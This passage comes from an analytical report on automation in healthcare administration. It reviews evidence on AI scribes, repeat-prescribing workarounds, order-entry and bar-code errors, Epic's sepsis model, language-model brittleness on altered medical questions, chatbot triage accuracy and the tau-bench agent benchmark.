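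A simulation from July 2026, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, produced a much larger effect. Primary-care clinicians spent 36.3% of a simulated consultation on notes when they wrote them by hand (about seven minutes of a 20-minute consultation) and 11.2% when they used a scribe (about two minutes). But consultations with a scribe were not significantly shorter, and clinicians spent extra time reviewing and editing the drafts. Some of the time saved on notes may have gone to the patient, which could be a better use of it than a shorter visit.

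The evidence on burnout shows why a comparison group matters. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six American health systems. After 30 days with a scribe, the share of outpatient clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. The study had no randomised control group, and clinicians who join in an especially bad month may feel better a month later even without a scribe. The review's pooled results on burnout were favourable on average, but its prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, included the possibility of no effect.

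None of these measures covers errors in the notes. A scribe can leave out a symptom, record the wrong dose or attribute a relative's illness to the patient. The doctor is supposed to catch such errors, but most doctors in Biro's experiment failed to correct those in drafted replies to patients. To measure the errors that remain, researchers would have to compare a recording of each consultation with the signed note, in both groups, since doctors also leave things out when they write notes themselves.

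An undetected error in a note can also spread to other transactions. If a scribe records that a patient has stopped taking a drug when she has only skipped a dose, software that handles renewals may refuse her next request, even though the software is working correctly.

### Outcomes that trials seldom measure

Researchers usually measure what changes quickly and often enough to count. Patients care about some outcomes that take longer or are rarer.

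| Automation | Measured in the trials above | Seldom or not yet measured |
|---|---|---|
| Order entry | Errors, preventable injuries | Deaths |
| Bar codes | Errors, judged potential for harm | Actual injuries, deaths |
| Eye screening | Accuracy, completed screening | Loss of sight |
| MASAI | Cancers found, readings, interval cancers | Deaths, results by ethnicity |
| AI scribes | Time, task load, burnout | Harm from errors in notes |

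*A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most evidence on AI for eye screening still concerns accuracy rather than patient outcomes. MASAI, a breast-screening trial, went further than most trials by following women for two years. Lång, who led it, told Live Science that the interval-cancer rate is a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. That is reasonable because interval cancers tend to be aggressive, but any effect on deaths remains an inference until researchers measure it directly.

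Counting them would take a very large trial. For rare events, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

8 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the event rates in the two groups. This gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a 20% fall in interval cancers from 1.76 per 1,000, a trial would need about 200,000 women in each group, nearly four times as many as MASAI had. If one woman in 2,000 died of breast cancer during the follow-up, detecting a 20% fall in deaths would take about 700,000 in each group.

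Harm to a small group of patients is even harder to detect. Suppose 1% of the women in MASAI's AI group, about 530, had an unusual condition that made the AI and the radiologists miss every cancer. Screening would normally find three or four cancers in a group that size. Missing them all would have lowered the total from 338 to about 335, and the trial's conclusion would have been the same.

MASAI could identify missed cancers later because a Swedish cancer registry records new diagnoses wherever they are made. Most routine transactions have no comparable registry. If software wrongly renews a prescription and the patient is hospitalised with kidney damage, the practice that approved the renewal may never learn that the two were connected.

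## Workplace studies of new errors and unofficial repairs

Trials count the errors that remain after a hospital automates a task, but they seldom record how staff got each case through the system. Researchers have to watch staff at work to learn this. Observation gives poor estimates of how common a problem is, but it can uncover problems that nobody had thought to count.

### Repeat prescribing in four British practices

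In *Receptionist input to quality and safety in repeat prescribing*, Swinglehurst, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2011) report on 395 hours of observation in four urban general practices, which they call Elm, Dale, Beech and Clover. Each practice's software kept a list of each patient's repeat drugs and printed prescriptions from it. Staff at all four gave similar descriptions of the routine, in which the patient asks for a drug, a receptionist finds it on the list and prints the prescription, and a doctor signs it.

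More than half of the requests the researchers watched did not fit this routine. The drug was not on the list, was listed under another name or at another dose, or had been requested too early or too late. Receptionists classed all of these as exceptions. That is a looser use of the word than the one defined earlier, because these requests did not look routine, and anyone could see on the screen that something didn't match.

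A program that completed only the requests that matched the list would have handed over about half of them. At Clover, which worked much like this, the researchers never saw a clerk issue a drug that wasn't on the list, and the clerks referred about 50% of requests to a doctor. At that rate, the receptionist in the Oxford fieldwork who handled around 80 prescriptions a day would send the doctors about 40 queries a day.

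In the other practices, receptionists resolved many of the mismatches themselves. They learned which brand names matched which generic drugs, phoned patients about unclear requests and kept notebooks of what they learned on the job. Even Clover's official protocol was a doctor's shortened version of a folder of notes the clerks had compiled, and the clerks kept using the folder. Today's language models could probably do much of the work of matching names and doses, since it relies on general knowledge.

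Other repairs relied on facts that only people in the building knew. When one patient phoned Clover for co-codamol, a painkiller that contains an opioid, the screen showed a note about possible overuse. The clerk remembered that a doctor had recently raised her allowance from 100 tablets to 200, and told her she would have to ask the doctor again. A colleague nearby overheard and said that the patient had made an urgent request to the out-of-hours service at the weekend. The clerk found nothing about this on the record, concluded that nobody had scanned in the service's letter yet, and left herself a note to look again later that day.

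A program reading the same record could have relied only on the note about overuse. The clerk learned the missing fact because she shared a room with someone who knew it, and so she waited when she might otherwise have gone ahead.

Receptionists also made clinical checks outside their official job. Some looked up when a patient on blood-pressure drugs had last had a reading and whether it was acceptable. Others considered whether a patient on antidepressants ought to see a doctor. They felt responsible for these checks because they believed that some doctors signed prescriptions without checking them thoroughly. The doctors were often unaware of the receptionists' checks. A practice that replaced its receptionists with software and relied on the doctor's signature might therefore remove the check that safety had mostly depended on.

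### When a repair creates a risk

This kind of initiative was sometimes dangerous. At Dale, a patient asked for tamoxifen, a breast-cancer drug, by stapling the request to an empty box. The drug was on neither the repeat list nor the list of past drugs, but the box came from the hospital pharmacy. The receptionist printed a prescription and added it to the doctor's pile, saying she knew he or she would sign it. This probably kept the patient supplied, but if the hospital had since changed the treatment, only a doctor working through a pile of prescriptions could have caught the error.

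At Elm, a receptionist found an antidepressant among a patient's past drugs and issued it with a sticky note reading "ok to give?" The doctor could tell from the note that she was unsure, but not what she had checked or why the drug had come off the list. Receptionists at Beech could also restart a past drug and print the prescription before a doctor had considered it. They attached a slip explaining the problem, but a doctor who disagreed had to undo a decision that the receptionist had in effect already made.

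Staff paid much less attention to patients who took too little of a drug. When Elm's software warned that a patient was underusing olanzapine, an antipsychotic, a receptionist said that they did nothing about underuse and typed "aware" to clear the message. If a patient stopped asking for a drug, the software tagged the record but prompted nobody to open it. Automated renewal would also miss patients who had stopped taking a drug if it acted only on requests, because those patients don't make any.

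Doctors made the records less reliable too. When a patient came in for a medication review, most tended to enter the code for a completed review whether or not they had discussed the drugs. A renewal program that required a review within the past year would accept that code as proof of one.

Beech handled uncertainty best, with little technology. Its protocol required receptionists to refer anything they weren't sure about to a doctor, using a photocopied slip that listed common problems. The doctor's answer often helped the receptionist deal with the next similar case. Doctors also walked through reception on the way to their rooms, so they were easy to ask. At Elm, receptionists thought some doctors disliked being approached, and the researchers never saw a receptionist ask a doctor for help before issuing a prescription.

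Clover's stricter rules prevented unauthorised prescriptions but also discouraged staff from raising concerns. A clerk there had learned on a course that potentially addictive drugs should generally not be on repeat lists. She often saw them on the practice's lists but did not feel able to tell the doctors.

Swinglehurst and colleagues did not count errors or follow patients, so their evidence can't show which practice was safest. *Protocol for using mixed methods and process improvement methodologies*, a plan for later research on receptionists, cites an error rate of 4.9% for repeat prescriptions, but that figure doesn't separate the errors that receptionists prevent from those they cause. The four practices in the Swinglehurst study may also not be typical, since they had agreed to months of observation and three were larger than average. But the mismatches had causes that most practices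 would have to deal with, such as hospital prescriptions and changes of dose.

### Errors that order entry introduced

Computerised order entry roughly halved medication errors in the pooled hospital studies, but it also made some errors more likely. Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005), in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, identified 22 types of these errors at a 750-bed American teaching hospital. They shadowed and interviewed staff, held focus groups and then surveyed 261 junior doctors about the problems this work had revealed.

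In one type of error, doctors mistook information about the pharmacy's stock for advice about doses. The order screen listed each drug in the unit sizes that the pharmacy stocked. Suppose patients usually need 20 or 30 mg of a drug, but the screen shows 10 mg because the pharmacy stocks only 10 mg tablets, which nurses can combine. A doctor who rarely prescribes the drug takes 10 mg as the usual dose, or the lowest effective one, and orders it. The patient then gets half or a third of the usual dose. A dose-range check may not catch this, since 10 mg could be right for a small or frail patient.

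In the previous three months, 73% of the doctors had used the display to find a low dose for an unfamiliar drug, and 82% to find the normal range. In *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*, a summary for policymakers, Koppel (2005) counts all of this as incorrect use, although some of the doses must have been right.

Another type of error arose because the system spread a patient's drugs over as many as 20 screens and made ordering a drug and cancelling one separate tasks. A doctor who changes a drug from every eight hours to every six has to enter the new order, then find the old one on another screen and cancel it. If a phone call interrupts her before she cancels it, or she assumes the new order has replaced it, both orders stay active and the patient is due seven doses a day instead of four. On a paper chart, both orders would often have been on the same page.

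About half of the doctors (51%) said the fragmented display had delayed them by several hours in cancelling a drug, and 72% had been unsure what a patient was taking. The patient's name also didn't appear on every screen, and 55% had trouble telling whose drugs they were ordering.

Some errors came from the way the system handled time. For example, a surgeon might ask in the evening for a test at 7 a.m. "tomorrow". If a junior doctor entered the order after midnight and still put "tomorrow", the patient waited an extra 24 hours.

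The survey measured how often doctors encountered these risks, not how often patients were harmed. Pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%, so they would have stopped some of the errors. The study did not directly compare the system with paper orders. Critics cited by American Medical News (2005) objected that the system dated from the late 1960s and that the researchers had studied it at only one site. Koppel and colleagues acknowledged that one hospital might not be typical, but noted that the system had once held as much as 60% of the market and saw no reason to think it was worse than its competitors.

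Similar errors turned up elsewhere. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* covers 2,522 reports of ordering errors, of which 51.9% involved computerized order entry, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Med ordering errors linked to CPOE use*. Wrong doses, duplicate orders and orders that never reached their destination were among the most common. The 51.9% is weak evidence on whether order entry is safer than paper, because a hospital that enters nearly every order by computer will trace many of its errors to the computer. But it does suggest that the problems were not limited to one old system.

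### Working around the bar code

Bar-code systems check a drug against a patient only if the nurse scans both at the bedside. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) reports 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes, based on observation, interviews, staff meetings and computer logs at five American hospitals. The table gives four of the workarounds.

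| Workaround | Likely reason | What the system no longer protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a spare copy of the wristband code, kept on a door frame, a cart or the nurse's belt | The wristband is missing, damaged or hard to reach | Giving the drug to the wrong patient |
| Scanning one packet several times | The full dose comes in several packets | A different drug or strength in the other packets |
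| Taking the scanner into the room without its computer | The cart is too big for the room or plugged into a socket outside | A mismatch, because the nurse can't see the alarm |
| Recording a dose before the patient takes it | The system asks for this straight after the scan, but preparing the drug takes time | A dose that the patient never swallows |

Most of these reasons have little to do with carelessness. When a patient is in pain and their wristband is too wet to scan, the nurse has to choose between giving the drug late and giving it without a proper scan. Flat batteries, unreliable wireless connections and torn drug labels forced the same choice. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a more recent review, still lists faulty labels and wristbands, inflexible systems and distractions among the barriers, so these problems were not limited to the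 technology's early years.

Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of about 308,000 doses logged at four hospitals. Some overrides were clearly sensible. If the pharmacy fills a 40 mg order with two 20 mg tablets, but the scanner accepts only the code for a 40 mg tablet, a nurse is right to override the scanner and give the two tablets.

The logs don't show some of the most dangerous workarounds. A nurse who scans a spare wristband code in the corridor triggers no alert, and the log records a correct match. A hospital that judged its wards by override rates could therefore encourage nurses to use spare codes, which would lower the rates but make patients less safe.

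### Why staff stop reading alerts

Staff who see too many warnings stop reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Nexus of Quality Use of Medicines, Pharmacists’ Activities, and the Emergency Department*, a review of medicines in emergency care, notes that repeated order-entry warnings led staff to overlook or override them. In Koppel's 2005 study, some doctors ignored allergy warnings, which appeared only after they had entered the order. These doctors had many other orders to enter, doubted the allergy information and expected the pharmacist to catch any real problem.

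This can happen even when the alerts are accurate by ordinary standards. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 orders are dangerous, and the software flags 9 of them along with 10% of the safe orders. It produces 1,008 alerts, and only one in 112 is real. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take nearly three hours. If staff end up reading only a fifth of them, they will see about two of the nine real warnings.

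Now suppose the hospital makes the software less sensitive, so that it flags 7 of the dangerous orders and 0.5% of the safe ones. It produces 57 alerts, and one in eight is real. If staff read four-fifths of them, they will see five or six real warnings. The less sensitive software protects more patients, provided that staff read a larger share of its alerts.

Receptionists at Beech had made a similar adjustment themselves. When the software warned that a patient was overusing a drug, they usually pressed the return key and carried on. Each independently told the researchers that they acted only if the usage figure was above 175%, meaning a 28-day supply had lasted less than 16 days. A single cutoff is crude, because overusing an opioid is more dangerous than overusing a skin cream. One receptionist at Elm instead considered the type of drug and the date of the last prescription.

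Order-entry systems also fail to warn when they should. *Finally some good news about CPOE*, in Today's Hospitalist, cites simulations at more than 200 hospitals in which the systems missed half of the routine faulty orders and a third of the potentially fatal ones. A hospital could add alerts to catch these, but each new false alarm would make staff less likely to read the other alerts.

### Order entry and deaths among children

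Delay was the suspected cause in the most serious report of harm from order entry. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, studied 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals to a children's hospital in Pittsburgh for specialist care. In the 13 months before order entry, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.8%), compared with 36 of 548 (6.6%) in the five months after. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high with order entry (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

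At the earlier death rate, about 15 of the 548 children would have died. About 21 more did, which is too many to put down to chance. Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005) reports that the hospital had introduced the system everywhere within six days, and that the researchers suggested it had increased the time needed to give drugs. A delay of a few minutes could be fatal for a child who arrives in shock, though it matters little for a routine prescription.

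*Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) found no change in deaths in the children's intensive care unit at another hospital during the 13 months after it introduced the same system. Before the launch, leaders from both hospitals had worked out together what had gone wrong in Pittsburgh. The second hospital prepared standard sets of orders so that doctors could enter them faster, and kept a way to obtain drugs outside the system in an emergency. It also stressed that doctors and nurses still had to talk face to face.

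Christopher Longhurst and colleagues found that deaths at Stanford's children's hospital fell by 20% after it introduced computerized order entry (*Decrease in hospital-wide mortality rate after implementation*, 2010). They estimated that there were 36 fewer deaths over 18 months, according to HealthLeaders' *At one hospital, computerized order system cut mortality by 20%* (2010). Today's Hospitalist calls this launch "big-bang" too, so a sudden change does not by itself explain the deaths in Pittsburgh. However, Stanford had prepared by studying other children's hospitals that used the same core system, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety*. Longhurst told Merrill, in *Study correlates CPOE with decreased mortality rates*, that urgent drugs reached patients 20% faster after the change.

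The difference in speed fits the idea that delay caused the deaths in Pittsburgh, but these studies can't prove it. Each was a before-and-after comparison at a single hospital, so other changes at the time could also explain the results. Pittsburgh's five months of follow-up did not cover every season, and they included the first weeks, when staff were slowest with the software. A temporary rise in deaths during those weeks would still be serious, but a hospital could prevent it with better preparation.

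Stanford's result has the opposite weakness, because deaths there may already have been falling. *CPOE May Reduce Mortality Rates, Calif. Study Finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that deaths had declined earlier, after rapid response teams were introduced in 2005, and that the comparison period went back to 2001. If deaths had been falling by 4% a year for other reasons, comparing two periods centred four years apart would show a fall of about 15% even if order entry had no effect. The researchers adjusted for several factors, but they could adjust only for those they had measured.

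Deaths rose at one hospital after it adopted the order-entry software but did not change at another that adopted the same software, so the effect probably depends on how a hospital introduces it. Differences between the patients could also explain some of the contrast. A stronger study would introduce order entry to wards in a random sequence and use the wards still on paper to see what else was changing.

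Evidence on computerised records in general is less alarming. Of the 54 studies in *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, 23 found significantly fewer deaths, 29 found no significant effect and two found significantly more deaths. This count weights small and large studies equally, and many of the 29 may have been too small to detect a modest benefit or harm.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

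A system can also cause delay by not giving an answer. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that were trying out Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease. Previously, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the images to a specialist, often in batches covering several weeks, and the results usually came back one to two weeks later. The software was meant to give a result while the patient was still at the clinic.

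Google had trained the software on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones, which made it less likely to give wrong answers. But MIT Technology Review reported that nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. IDx-DR, by contrast, failed to give a result for only about 4% of patients in its main American trial.

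The clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected image, and sometimes spent time retaking or editing it. Slow internet connections added to the delay because the software ran on remote computers. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only 10 in the first two hours.

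Suppose a clinic screens 100 patients, 10 of whom have disease that needs a specialist. The software rejects the images of 20 patients and reads the other 80 correctly, referring 8 of them for disease. The 20 patients with rejected images also need appointments, though only about 2 of them have the disease. So about 18 of the 28 referrals are needless, even with no diagnostic errors.

A later report, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found the system 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, with specialists checking every image. The screening led to 31.5% of patients being referred for disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images. Better lighting would presumably have reduced the number of ungradable images in the 11 clinics. The clinics might also have spared some patients the journey by emailing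 rejected images to a specialist, as they had done before.

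## Tests of AI on unusual cases and repeated tasks

A hospital or benefits office would rather find problems like the rejected photographs in the Thai clinics before it relies on a system. Researchers look for such problems by testing systems on cases unlike the ones the developers used, or by repeating a task to see whether the result changes.

### Four causes of brittle failure

Suppose a company builds a program that flags unsafe prescription renewals, and it works well at the city practices that supplied the data. It could still fail elsewhere because the population is different. A university practice has younger and healthier patients, so fewer of its requests are unsafe. Even if the program separates safe requests from unsafe ones exactly as well as before, more of its alerts will be false. The share of alerts that are real is

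s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)],

where p is the share of requests that are unsafe, s is the share of unsafe requests the program flags and f is the share of safe requests it flags. If s is 60% and f is 10%, then 31% of alerts are real when 7% of requests are unsafe, but only 11% when 2% are. In practice s and f often change too, because the training data included few patients like the new ones.

Doctors can record care differently even when the patients are the same. Swinglehurst and colleagues observed some doctors entering the code for a medication review without discussing the drugs. If the program was trained on records from practices where doctors enter the code only after a real review, it will give the code too much weight at practices where they enter it without one.

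A program can perform badly on a rare subgroup without much effect on its average accuracy. If it is right for 99% of ordinary patients but only 40% of transplant patients, who make up one patient in 200, its overall accuracy is still 98.7%.

The last cause is a familiar-looking case with one decisive change, such as a repeat request for an acne drug from a patient who has just become pregnant. Many exceptions are like this, and a system that relies on resemblance to past cases tends to miss them.

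| Cause | What goes wrong | A test that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed population | The mix of cases differs from the training data | Run the system on another site's past cases |
| Changed recording practice | The same entry means something else | Compare how sites record the same event |
| Rare subgroup | The average hides a group with many errors | Report accuracy by group, with enough cases in each |
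| One decisive change | The usual answer no longer fits | Alter one fact in a case the system gets right |

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's reaction to an infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis and alerted staff when the score was high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

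Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing at random. When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, they measured an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

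The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

A later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), lists three suspected reasons. First, the original model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a model can look accurate on past records by detecting the doctor's suspicion. Second, Epic had defined sepsis by non-clinical labels, such as billing codes, which depend on how a hospital records its work. Third, the model did not work as well on patients at other hospitals.

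Nobody has measured how much each of these contributed, but the results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations with AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's claimed range. A hospital could have learned little from either result about how well the model would work on its own patients.

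Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the second version trains on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. These changes address recording practice and population. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, and the new one did better at all four.

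| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with the model set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Most alerts were still false, and the systems still needed different cutoffs. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to flag every patient with a score of 14 or more, while Emory could use a cutoff of 37. With Emory's cutoff, Michigan would have missed many more patients.

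The 60% figure also leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available, because early scores without one are unreliable. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

When the new version caught sepsis, it typically warned doctors between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before they first showed signs of suspecting it, so its warnings did not just reflect their suspicions. But hospitals have been slow to switch. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

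### Medical questions with one decisive change

The leading language models on Vals AI's *MedQA leaderboard* are nearly tied at about 96% on MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and Vals AI has archived the test. A model could reach this score by working through each case or by matching it to similar questions in its training data. Researchers distinguish between the two by altering questions so that the familiar answer is no longer correct.

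In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. The medical facts had not changed, so a model that had worked out the original answer should have selected the new option.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in percentage points |
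|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85% to 93% | 49% to 62% | 26 to 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

The three models in the third row fell by 26, 34 and 37 points, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which model had which drop. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which fell least, are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

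Part of the drop may come from the format, because recognising a right answer is easier than ruling out every wrong one. Doctors might also do worse on the altered questions, but Bedi and colleagues did not test any doctors.

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) included doctors in their tests for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They wrote 100 new questions, called mARC-QA, to exploit the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar problem prompts a practised solution that doesn't work. In one question, a patient takes an anticoagulant, which usually suggests a possible brain bleed, but the patient was born without a brain. In another, the patient's blood pressure reading comes from an amputated limb. The model o1 suggested measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

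Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 52%, and DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each scored 50%. OpenAI's o1 scored 48%, although it leads the MedQA leaderboard with 96.5%. The questions were new, so there are no scores on an original version to compare these with. The models were also overconfident, as the theory of unfamiliar cases would predict.

Some questions gave a test result just past the usual cutoff for treatment, then added a fact that made the cutoff irrelevant. Of the 100 questions, 53 included the option to ask for more information. Both kinds resemble the cases a renewal system handles when a blood test is slightly abnormal or a hospital letter is missing.

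By January 2026 the strongest reasoning models had caught up with physicians on mARC, and the top five answered 55% to 70% of the questions that physicians most often missed. Like physicians, the models that caught up still got about a third of all the questions wrong. The questions have also been public since the original study, so newer models may have trained on them. Better scores on mARC do not establish that the drop on "none of the other answers" questions has narrowed as much.

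*MedEinst* (2026) examines models' errors on pairs of similar cases where one piece of evidence changes the diagnosis. Some models never mentioned the evidence, while others mentioned it but still settled on the most likely diagnosis. More advanced models, including GPT-5, sometimes invented a mechanism to make the contradictory evidence fit the wrong diagnosis. This is harder for a reviewer to catch than an omission, because the explanation appears to account for the evidence.

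### Chatbots on triage

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Receptionists do some of it whenever they book an appointment, and many people now ask a chatbot how urgently they need care. Under-triage, where the advice is less urgent than it should be, is more dangerous than over-triage.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health tool soon after its launch in January 2026. They wrote 60 short patient descriptions and ran each in 16 versions that varied details such as race, sex and whether friends played down the symptoms. The tool had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department.

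When only one answer was correct, the AI was right 93% of the time for semi-urgent cases but only 48% of the time for emergencies. It underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 emergency responses, and 28 of those errors concerned one asthma scenario. One response described raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but treated the findings as insufficient proof of immediate respiratory failure. The AI never underestimated the urgency of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis.

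Irrelevant details could change the outcome. When a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner with crisis-line details appeared in all 16 versions. When the researchers added normal blood-test results, it appeared in none, although normal results do not reduce the danger.

The widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health under-triages half of emergencies is based on 64 responses, to 16 versions each of only four descriptions covering two conditions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that the rate also depends on how models have to answer. They tested other leading models because they did not have access to ChatGPT Health.

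Researchers tested several models on an asthma case they had written. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a lettered option, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of 25 runs with lettered options and in all 25 with free answers. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

The effect was reversed on the original study's four emergency descriptions. Six models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format and 50% of the time when they gave free-form answers to messages rewritten in a patient's style. All of the under-triaged free-form answers advised same-day care, which the scale counted as less than an emergency. 60% of the free-form answers told the patient to seek more urgent care if certain signs were present, which a test that allows only one message can't score properly.

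So the 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in general, but it is good evidence that ChatGPT Health handled one kind of worsening asthma badly. The format effect matters for offices too, because a model that must output "approve", "refuse" or "hand over" may decide differently than when it writes a paragraph. An office therefore has to test the model with the output format it will use.

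Other 2026 tests found lower rates of under-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers breathing problems, and *Large language models for late-life depression* covers older patients with depression. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviews earlier studies of dedicated triage tools.

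| Test | Cases counted | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing problems | 50 high-risk responses per model | ChatGPT-5.5 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16%, Grok 4.1 22% |
| Late-life depression | 90 responses per chatbot, all levels of urgency | ChatGPT 10%, Gemini 16%, Doubao 22% |
| Dedicated triage tools | Varies by study | 2% to 17% |

The studies of dedicated tools reported no serious harm attributable to AI triage, but some were small. One included 126 assessments, too few to rule out a serious harm rate slightly above 2%.

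The mix of test cases can also make a system look better than it is. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models were right 89% of the time, but half of the cases needed immediate emergency care. A program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50% on that test and far less in a normal clinic.

Asking the chatbots how sure they were would not have caught many of the dangerous errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 cases where they under-triaged an emergency.

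### A simulated customer and a written policy

Medical questions test one decision at a time. Many administrative transactions also require the system to find out what the person wants, look up records, follow a policy and update a database. *τ-bench* (2024) tests all of this using an invented airline and an invented online shop.

In each task, one language model plays a customer with a goal, such as changing a flight. The AI agent being tested has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. In one task, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel the booking and make a new one. After each task, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state. According to *CAST* (2026), the shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change data.

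An office needs an agent that succeeds every time, so the benchmark also reports pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at the same task succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark averages this over all the tasks. For example, an agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a pass^1 of 75% and a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%. Its pass^8 is zero, because not all eight trials succeeded.

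When attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is p^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row. To have a 90% chance of eight straight successes, it would need to succeed about 98.7% of the time. This matters to a patient who renews a prescription every month, since one wrong refusal can leave her without tablets.

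A model's chance of success varies from task to task. In 2024, GPT-4o had a pass^1 (the average success rate on a single attempt) of about 61% in the shop and 35% at the airline. If every shop task had been equally hard, its pass^8 (the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task) would have been about 2%. It was actually about 25%, so GPT-4o must have completed some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

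Whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks affects what an office can do about the failures. Suppose one agent fails a random 10% of attempts, while another always completes 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. Both have a pass^1 of 90%, but pass^8, the chance that an agent completes a task in all eight attempts, is 43% for the first and 90% for the second. If the office can recognise the kinds of task the second agent fails, it can send them to staff, but it has no similar way to deal with random failures.

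### Scores in 2026

Current models do far better on the original tasks. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) ran recent models three times on each task of a revised English version, which also includes a telephone company. The best single-attempt success rates in their comparison were 87% for the airline (GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2), 89% for the shop (Qwen3.5 397B) and nearly 99% for the telephone company (also Qwen3.5 397B).

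Some of the remaining failures come from flaws in the benchmark. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were invalid. In some, the agent had to choose between several payment cards without enough information, so success depended on luck. On the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 95% of the time.

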